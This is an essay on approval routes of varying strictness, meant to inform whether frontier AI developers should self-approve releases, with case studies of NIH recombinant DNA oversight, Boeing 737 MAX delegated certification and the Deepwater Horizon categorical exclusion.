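# Fast-track and self-certified approval for powerful AI systems

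## How approval routes of different strictness work

Many activities that can hurt outsiders need permission first. For example, an airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft without approval. Approval rules set who makes the decision and how closely they must look. Regulators usually examine some cases in full and approve others after a shorter review, on a hired inspector's report, or on the operator's own assurance. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. It is most difficult for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, where the question is whether a developer should ever approve its own release.

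The developer knows the system best and has the staff and computers to test it, so review by an authority that lacks them may add months of delay and catch little. But the developer also profits from releasing the model on time, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no say. Whether developers should approve their own releases depends largely on how self-approval works in practice. Regulators have decades of experience with several arrangements between leaving the decision entirely to the developer and requiring a government licence.

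### From exemption to full approval

Approval tiers are routes to permission that differ in how much outside review they require. A light route is any tier that requires less outside review than full approval.

Exemption is the least strict route. A legislature or an authority decides once, on general evidence about a class of cases, that no case in the class needs approval. The operator then usually judges whether its own case belongs to the class. Under notification, the operator must tell the authority, normally on a form that describes the plan, but may proceed without waiting for a decision. The authority can still object later, but by then it has to stop something that is already running, which is harder than refusing permission at the start.

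Under self-certification, the operator formally approves its own facility or product by declaring, before it starts, that the rules have been met. The evidence is the operator's own tests and records, which the authority might not ask for until something has gone wrong. This works only if the rules are precise enough that two honest people would interpret them the same way. Unlike a declaration that a boiler withstands a stated pressure, a declaration that a product is "acceptably safe" is mostly the signer's opinion.

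Delegated approval and third-party assessment both add a second reviewer, normally before the activity starts. In delegated approval, a public authority lets others approve on its behalf. These are sometimes the operator's own staff, who read much the same file an official would have read. In third-party assessment, an outside body, usually paid by the operator, checks the operator's documents against the rules and may run tests. Either reviewer may therefore have to decide against an operator that employs or pays them.

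Full approval means that a public authority examines the case and must say yes before the activity starts, so the activity cannot go ahead if the authority doesn't respond. A fast track keeps the authority in charge but shortens the deadlines, drops stages or asks for less evidence. Ranking routes by strictness is only approximate, because how closely a case is examined also depends on the reviewers and the time they have. A committee of colleagues that includes two stubborn outsiders may examine a case more closely than an auditor who hopes to be rehired, and a fast track may amount to little more than notification if the deadline is too short for the authority to read the evidence.

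Someone also has to decide which tier a facility, product or model belongs to. A statute can set this classification with a list or a threshold, an authority can decide it case by case, or the operator can decide it alone. An operator that classifies its own case has much of the control over how strictly it is reviewed, even where the upper tiers are strict. Regimes also need a rule on substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to require a new assessment. Otherwise, an operator could get a modest design approved and alter it afterwards.

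### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets out most of these routes in a single document covering experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different sources and copy it in living cells. The current version, NIH (2024), sorts these experiments into six categories.

| Example of the work | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
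| Exact copies of a DNA sequence from one natural source | The investigator, who finds the work exempt and need not register it | No outside decision |
| Work in which every component comes from harmless microbes | The investigator starts; the local committee reviews | After a notice filed on starting |
| Altering a microbe that causes human disease | The local committee | Before the start |
| Putting recombinant DNA into human volunteers | The committee at the trial site, plus any other regulator with a say | Before the start |
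| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum | NIH's policy office, which sets the containment, and the local committee | Before the start |
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that medicine needs against it | The NIH Director and the local committee | Before the start, after at least 15 days of public comment |

The scientist who leads the project, called the investigator, makes the first risk assessment. It begins with the microbe's Risk Group, which runs from 1, for microbes not associated with disease in healthy adults, to 4, for microbes likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. The investigator then considers how the planned change might affect the microbe. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". If the committee must approve the work before it starts, the investigator files a signed document that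 names the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the host organism, any foreign protein the host will make and the planned containment.

That committee is the Institutional Biosafety Committee, which each institution sets up itself. It needs at least five members, two of whom must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Members may not help approve a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. This is a fairly pure form of delegated approval, since NIH writes the rules, the committee applies them, and NIH never sees most of the files.

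NIH kept some controls over its delegates. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover a kind of experiment, NIH must set the containment for it before a committee may authorise it. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can cut its funding or require prior NIH approval for any or all of its recombinant DNA projects, which in effect moves the institution to a stricter tier. NIH also has a fast track, which lets a proposal skip the Director's review if NIH's policy office finds it equivalent to one the Director has already approved.

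The lower tiers have weaker checks on classification. An experiment within the Guidelines that fits none of the other categories goes to the notice tier, and the investigator determines whether that tier applies. The person who wants to start the work therefore also decides whether it can start without prior approval. The committee can catch a mistake when it reviews the notice, but the experiment has begun by then.

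### How NIH relaxed the tiers

The scheme was far stricter at first. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that a new gene might turn a harmless laboratory bacterium into the source of a highly infectious disease (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Congressional Research Service). A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues in 1974 to put off certain experiments, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that most work go ahead under containment matched to its supposed risk. NIH based its first guidelines on that advice in 1976. It prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets with glove ports. For some, it also required bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory.

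*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, describes a June 1977 workshop at which experts agreed that the bacterium *E. coli* K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it a pathogen. About 80 percent of all studies used K-12, so this conclusion covered most of the research. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment requirements for most experiments and exempted the classes it thought least hazardous. The same revision put outsiders on the local committees and enlarged NIH's national advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists, to 25 members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

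According to Johnson, NIH then loosened the route for K-12 work in two steps. From January 1980, many investigators no longer had to send NIH the details of their experiments and only had to notify the local committee. In July 1981, within five years of the first guidelines, NIH exempted K-12 research altogether, which ended federal oversight of the most common kind of experiment.

In April 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival text by the group's chair, Susan Gottesman. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and kept prior review for certain experiments. The rules never bound companies that took no federal money. Talbot counted 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress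 in 1977, none of which reached the floor of either house.

In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the Guidelines and also cover other biohazards, including natural pathogens. The draft has three tiers, which require approval by NIH and the committee, by the committee alone, or by one committee member or a small group acting for the rest. The current rules do not permit this last kind of delegation, according to NIH's side-by-side comparison (NIH, 2026). Delegated reviewers could refer a case to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it. The notice tier would disappear, so all covered work would need prior approval from at least one committee member. New agents without an established risk classification would go to NIH first. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for fall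 2026.

The strictest end of the scale, by contrast, has become stricter. On July 28, 2026, the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy also introduces higher-level independent assessments for some other risky projects.

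### The safety record and the critics

The early safety record of the recombinant DNA technique itself is good. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories over more than ten years, and Talbot wrote that "no actual hazard has been demonstrated". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also reports that within a few years experience had shown the dangers to be minimal.

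This is weak evidence that the local committees work, because if nearly all the experiments were harmless, a committee that approved every file unread would have had the same record. Judging the committees requires knowing how many dangerous proposals reached them and how many they stopped, and the public has had little information on either. Institutions report significant accidents to NIH, but outsiders have had to request the reports under freedom of information law. Committees have had to post their minutes online only for meetings since June 1, 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Under the draft, institutions would publish every incident report and NIH would issue an annual summary.

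The obvious objection to the committees is that they may not be independent. Under the rule, three members of a five-person committee can be insiders, who may be reviewing their own colleagues at an institution partly funded by the grants in question. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* points out that most committees also oversee other dangerous research that NIH does not require them to review. Others complain that the committees spend their time on trivial cases. NIH partly agrees, since one stated aim of the draft is to remove red tape for low-risk research.

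The worry about independence is based on the idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery because the industry holds the information, trains many of the experts, may later employ the officials, and cares intensely about rulings that the public barely notices. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A light approval route makes capture easier because the person who approves a system may already work for its operator.

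The K-12 exemption seems better explained by learning than by regulatory capture. By the time of the exemption, the expert consensus on K-12 was four years old, and the advisory committee that voted for the exemption refused to make the rules voluntary. Since 1978, NIH had also published each proposed change at least 30 days before an open meeting, so opponents had a chance to speak. Capture remains possible, because NIH funds the research it regulates, the committee voted for the exemption after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for it, and the experts who judged K-12 harmless came largely from the research community that stood to gain. Without independent evidence, it is hard to tell a captured regulator from a well-informed one, since both can relax the same rules in the same order.

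### When a light route costs less

The economic case for light routes fits in one line. Let p be the chance that a submission is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous one gets through, d the chance that review catches it, and C the cost of review, including the cost of delay. A route's total expected cost is then C + p × H × (1 − d): the price of the review plus the harm that it misses. Comparing the two routes, the light one costs less overall when

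p × H × (d_full − d_light) < C_full − C_light

The left side is the extra harm to expect from looking less closely, and the right side is the saving.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 submission in 1,000 is dangerous, that full review catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and light review 50 percent, and that light review saves 2 million dollars per submission. If a dangerous system that gets through causes 1 billion dollars of harm, light review adds 0.001 × 0.3 × 1 billion, or 300,000 dollars, of expected harm per submission, well below the saving. If it causes 100 billion dollars of harm, the added expected harm is 30 million dollars, fifteen times the saving. The two routes break even at a harm of about 6.7 billion dollars.

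In these terms, the K-12 evidence lowered p, and a lighter tier was the right response. The best economic argument against full review of a new technology also follows from the formula. If officials have no good tests, d_full may be hardly higher than d_light, and the public then waits longer for a review that catches almost nothing extra.

The comparison can't show which route is better when nobody knows p. If the harm is 100 billion dollars and p is anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the light route's extra expected harm is between 300,000 and 300 million dollars per submission, so it could be either the better choice or a much worse one. Waiting for a track record helps only a little. If p is 1 in 1,000, as before, a submission on the light route has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the harm, so a thousand submissions would pass without an accident about 61 percent of the time,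 compared with about 82 percent under full review. A regulator could easily see no accidents on the light route even if it loses an average of 28 million dollars per submission compared with full review.

Irreversible harm causes a different problem. Averages are a good guide when savings on many cases can offset an occasional loss, but a poor one when a single loss ends the series or falls on people whom no payment can compensate. Delay usually leaves the choice open, but release may not, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them. The formula leaves out the value of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value. Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives, so this consideration does not always favour the stricter route.

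The formula also assumes that whoever picks the tier counts all of H, but an operator has little reason to. A company worth 1 billion dollars can lose no more than that, however large the damage. If the possible harm is 100 billion dollars, the company weighs 300,000 dollars of its own expected loss against 2 million saved, as in the first example. Even an honest company will choose the light route, although the expected cost to everyone is 30 million dollars. Dishonesty makes things worse, because operators with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid review, which raises p in the light tier above the average. Written hazard categories, which nuclear authorities use and some proposals would adapt for AI, limit the operator's discretion, but someone still has to measure the system to assign it a category, and the measurements often come from the operator.

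## Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer's staff approving its own designs

Some proposals for AI would copy aircraft certification, which already lets a manufacturer's employees measure hazards and approve the measurements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. It issued one in March 2017 for the Boeing 737 MAX, the newest version of an airliner that dates from 1967. Boeing employees had approved most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Within two years of the first passenger flight, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

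### How the FAA delegates approval

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private people. Since 2005 it has delegated this work to companies through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, in which a unit inside an authorised company acts for the FAA. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they had to act as the FAA's "authorized representatives" when doing delegated work.

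A project begins when the FAA and the manufacturer settle which rules apply. The manufacturer writes certification plans explaining how it will show compliance with each rule, then runs the tests and analyses. Either an FAA engineer or an authorised representative reads the evidence and decides whether the design complies. The FAA can retain any of these decisions, and it can move work between its engineers and the representatives during the project. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA should review the representatives' work, focusing on the greatest risks.

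The FAA delegates partly because it has too few people and partly because the manufacturer knows its own system better. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, of whom only 24 were engineers, and those engineers had to cover five aircraft families. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Most other aviation authorities delegate too.

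Four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved in safety-critical or novel ones.

Delegation is more than 50 years old, but the 2005 programme changed who controlled the delegates. Previously the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under the new programme, experienced companies could appoint and manage their own representatives. At Boeing, managers and advisers stood between these representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to cut the number of queries the specialists received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle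 Times* that engineers used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made, and believed that this check had gone.

An FAA spokesperson told a watchdog group that the agency "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". This is legally correct, because only the FAA could issue the certificate Boeing needed to start delivering the MAX. In practice, the difference depends on how much of the work the FAA reviews. If one Boeing employee accepts the test plan, another accepts the result and no FAA official reads either, the arrangement differs from self-certification only in the employees' sense of duty to the FAA.

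The FAA reviewed less of the MAX itself as certification went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans at the outset, and more later. The panel did not think this practice was widespread with other companies.

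### How Boeing rated MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This tended to make the nose rise too readily when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack). In one required test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots felt the control column slacken where the rules demand a smooth force. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When those did not solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

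Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be and the more analysis the manufacturer must do. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated MCAS acting when it should not as major in normal flight, according to a 2019 review by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. Outside the normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, Boeing rated it as hazardous, which limits the chance to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

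Boeing met that limit partly by factoring in its estimate that the aircraft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being outside the normal range, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA's guidance offers the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing test flights, not for this kind of calculation. The danger also lay in normal flight, where a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, as it did on both accident flights.

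Boeing also based the ratings on the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would shift by little more than one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The panel found no study that supported the guidance, and several in which ordinary pilots took much longer.

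In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". This was one pilot in one session, but Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

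How Boeing described MCAS also affected how closely the FAA looked at it. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid more training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA made Southwest's 737 pilots train in a simulator for the MAX, and Southwest had 200 on firm order.

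Boeing disputes that it concealed MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing's lawyer wrote that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system many times, by name, and had called it new. The committee answered that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence but played down its significance. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly concluded that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification that would rarely activate, so the FAA did not make it a priority.

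### The 2016 redesign

In early 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. On March 30, 2016, two Boeing managers approved a stronger MCAS to correct this. The original could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time, while the new one could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and could do so repeatedly. At 0.27 degrees per second, one full activation took about nine seconds, so the assumption that pilots would step in after four seconds now mattered far more.

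Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, was one of the two. He later told the House committee that at the time he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to react. He had relied on the advice of engineers, none of whom reported to him.

After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing did not resubmit it as a new hazard, reassess it, or analyse what a single failure, or several together, would now do. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the weaker version. The FAA had at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but then delegated the review to Boeing. It received only a summary of the hazard analysis, at the stage when official flight tests begin, which the panel judged much too late to influence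 the design.

Knowledge of the change therefore depended on which FAA office happened to come across it.

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew of the stronger MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the first crash. Hours after Boeing approved the redesign, it agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
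| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervising Boeing's representatives | Nothing until after the first crash. It had delegated the MCAS work, and Boeing did not notify it |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | It knew, because its pilots took part in the tests, but did not tell the other two |

The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request about the manual.

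Boeing's representatives noticed the two weaknesses that later proved fatal. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS kept working against the pilot, a representative raised both the repeated activation and the effect of false sensor readings. Colleagues reviewed the matter, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

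### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

The obvious explanation is that employees protect their employer, and some evidence supports it. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. Boeing settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Investigators had found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead, so the settlement barred the two most senior people in the delegated unit from advocating for the company.

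In November 2016, at the height of the MAX work, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The two managers who had approved the MCAS redesign knew of the survey but did not consider the pressure a significant problem. The FAA also formally found undue pressure after interviewing the representatives, and in August 2020 it proposed fining Boeing about $1.2 million over it.

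Fear of reprisal explains only part of the silence. The representatives who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 did speak up, but to colleagues. Boeing's procedures told them to try to solve a problem inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and afterwards had to submit a summary of the conversation. Their formal task was only to decide whether the design met the rules, so they had no grounds to refuse one that was dangerous but broke no rule.

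The same habit appeared in a less critical system, a cockpit alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet, although it was part of the approved design. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Before the first crash, Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect without telling the FAA or the airlines.

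### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a crew from the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew a MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but their log entry did not mention cutting the power. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes with 189 people on board.

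The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals, but the order did not mention MCAS. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep.

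### Was delegation at fault?

The investigators agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about delegation. The House committee, whose report Democratic staff wrote, blamed Boeing's assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. It considered the delegation to Boeing excessive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. It thought the FAA had not stayed engaged with MCAS, and that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable, calling the delegation system effective.

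The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing models. Boeing had sought an amended certificate for the MAX, a form of approval by similarity to an earlier product, which let it keep some older standards where the design had not changed. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

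Supporters of delegation can point to a strong safety record. In the two decades to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger was killed on a US airline, with about 10 to 11 million flights a year. If letting manufacturers' staff approve designs were very dangerous in itself, we would expect more deaths.

These safety figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The count covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. It also reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. And most of the aircraft flying in those years came from designs that the FAA had approved before 2005, when it still appointed the representatives itself. The record is good evidence that some form of delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it provides little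 evidence about the newer form.

The best argument against blaming delegation is that FAA staff also failed when they made the decisions themselves, so requiring more government approvals would not necessarily have made the review more independent. The Aircraft Evaluation Group let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual, and FAA test pilots knew of the redesign but told nobody who could have acted on it. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, on protection for the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of the testing for the MAX's return to service.

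Delegation still made the failure more likely. FAA engineers needed to see enough of Boeing's work to judge it, and each task they handed over left them knowing less about the next. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, three unions of aviation staff objected to an FAA plan to shift engineers from checks before approval to audits afterwards, warning that such audits would rarely find an unsafe feature. In 2015, the inspector general had found that FAA reviews of delegated units often turned up paperwork errors rather than safety problems.

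Many FAA employees shared the unions' concern. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the wider safety organisation replied to the survey, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to respond, but the result fits the other evidence.

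### The 2020 law and Boeing's certificates since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but changed several of the conditions that had let MCAS escape proper scrutiny. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings and possible failures of any system that commands important flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate the safety review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

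Other provisions concern the employees' conflict of interest. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a delegated unit at a company that designs aircraft, which restores part of the pre-2005 arrangement. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop members from talking to FAA staff, and it is illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with their work. The manufacturer still pays the members' salaries. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to furlough.

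The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, but the inspector general wrote in 2021 that it was "not clear" whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit.

Every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, separate from the type certificate for the design, to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit used to issue these on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took over the job for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. It has since returned part of the job to Boeing.

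Government inspectors were signing off on every new MAX when, in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died, but the accident is a warning against relying on final approval. The missing bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall of the finished aircraft, so someone would have had to check the work while it was under way to catch the error.

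In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch the production line more closely. It had already renewed Boeing's overall delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

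## Deepwater Horizon: an oil well exempted from detailed review

The regulator of the 737 MAX handed most of its review to the manufacturer, but the regulator of the Macondo well decided that one whole layer of review was unnecessary. The well, which caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history, lay under almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, where BP was exploring for oil with a leased rig called the Deepwater Horizon. In 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling, approved BP's plan without studying what a spill from the well might do, because the well belonged to a class of projects that officials had judged harmless in the 1980s.

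### How a categorical exclusion works

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act, including before they issue a permit, but it does not forbid harmful projects. If an agency expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement and publishes a draft for comment. If it is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. The agency can skip both if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that it has found do not normally have significant effects.

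An agency creates the exclusion once, after public comment, and officials then only have to check each project for "extraordinary circumstances". The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, reviews an agency's procedures but not each use of an exclusion, according to its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). An excluded project may still need permission. MMS had to approve BP's exploration plan and drilling permits, but it could do so without an environmental study of the site.

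The exclusions that MMS used dated from 1981 and 1986. About nine in ten of the 3,754 wells drilled in more than 1,000 feet of water by 2010 were drilled after 1986. The exclusion for exploration plans made exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and "new or unusual technology", which might have covered Macondo. But the text did not specify how deep or how untested, so the officials handling the plan had to decide whether the exceptions applied.

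### What MMS knew about spills

Before it reviewed BP's plan, MMS had completed two environmental impact statements in April 2007, one for the national leasing programme and one for a set of lease sales in the Gulf. That October it assessed the sale that included BP's block and found nothing new. The exclusion reviews in March and April 2009 covered subjects such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries, but not blowouts (uncontrolled flows of oil and gas), because the earlier studies had covered those. MMS appears to have followed its own procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*.

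In the 2007 studies, MMS put the chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more in the central Gulf at 69 to 86 percent over 40 years. It also considered spills above 10,000 barrels, but concluded that oil from deep water would break down before reaching shore and do minimal harm. BP's exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels per day. Another part of MMS compared that figure with BP's claim that it could handle 300,000 barrels per day, but neither number appeared in the environmental documents. The law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

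MMS did not consider a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable, because none had happened in US waters in the period it examined. This was a mistake, because the absence of past spills did not prove that the risk was negligible. If each deepwater well had a 1 in 1,250 chance of a catastrophic blowout, a run of 3,750 wells without one would still happen about 5 percent of the time, so even the full record up to 2010 could not firmly rule that rate out. Companies drilled about 140 deepwater wells a year after 1986, so the same rate would produce a catastrophe about every nine years. When MMS assessed deepwater drilling in 2000, it cited 901 deepwater wells without a major blowout, a record compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 300 per well.

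MMS also relied on the wrong record. The record left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the same gulf that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, although MMS discussed that accident elsewhere in its documents. It also mixed old wells with newer ones in deeper water, where a blowout is harder to stop and, by MMS's own 2000 estimate, could take up to 120 days to control. MMS gave little weight to smaller failures, which were common enough to measure. By its figures, about 7 in every 1,000 new wells blew out and about a fifth of blowouts spilled something, or roughly one spill per 700 wells.

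### Permits approved in hours

BP filed more than ten applications as it changed the design of the Macondo well. The dates below come from the Council on Environmental Quality, except the last, which comes from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) by the lead investigator for President Obama's Oil Spill Commission.

| BP's request | Date filed | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drill the well | May 13, 2009 | 9 days |
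| Revised permit, with the Deepwater Horizon replacing a damaged rig | January 25, 2010 | 4 days |
| Drill around a stuck pipe | March 15, 2010 | Same day |
| Revise that permit | April 15, 2010 | Same day |
| Set a cement plug deeper than the rules allowed | April 16, 2010 | Under 90 minutes |

One engineer in the New Orleans office reviewed several hundred permits a year, including BP's. Of three applications from April 14 and 15, the first two contained mistakes about the steel casing lining the well, and all three gave a cement volume of 26 barrels when BP planned to pump 60. MMS approved all three. The errors suggest that MMS did not read the applications closely, though a quick review of a small change is not necessarily careless.

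In its April 16 request, BP sought approval for its procedure to seal the well until it returned to produce oil. The rules required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. BP asked to set it 3,000 feet down and gave its reasons in 40 words. It also planned to replace thousands of feet of heavy drilling mud, whose weight holds back oil and gas, with seawater before setting the plug. The official who approved the request accepted that BP needed the depth to fit a locking device, but admitted having no training in such devices. Nobody at MMS considered that the well would then depend on a single barrier, the cement at the bottom.

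MMS staff noticed risks in some other features of the design but did not ask for changes. They saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules, much like the Boeing representatives who found "No real requirement violation" in MCAS. One MMS employee feared being held responsible if BP took advice that turned out badly. The rules had large gaps, including no requirement for a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in.

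### The blowout and the Commission's findings

BP ran that test anyway on April 20, 2010. It showed a leak, but BP's supervisors and the crew from Transocean, the rig's owner, misread the result. They kept replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, before anyone closed it. The explosion killed 11 men. The well flowed for 87 days, and federal scientists estimated that it released 4.9 million barrels, of which response ships captured about 800,000. In the case over BP's penalty, a federal court later adopted a lower figure of 3.19 million barrels spilled. By the scientists' estimate, Macondo took about four hours to pass 10,000 barrels, where the largest size class in the 2007 studies begins.

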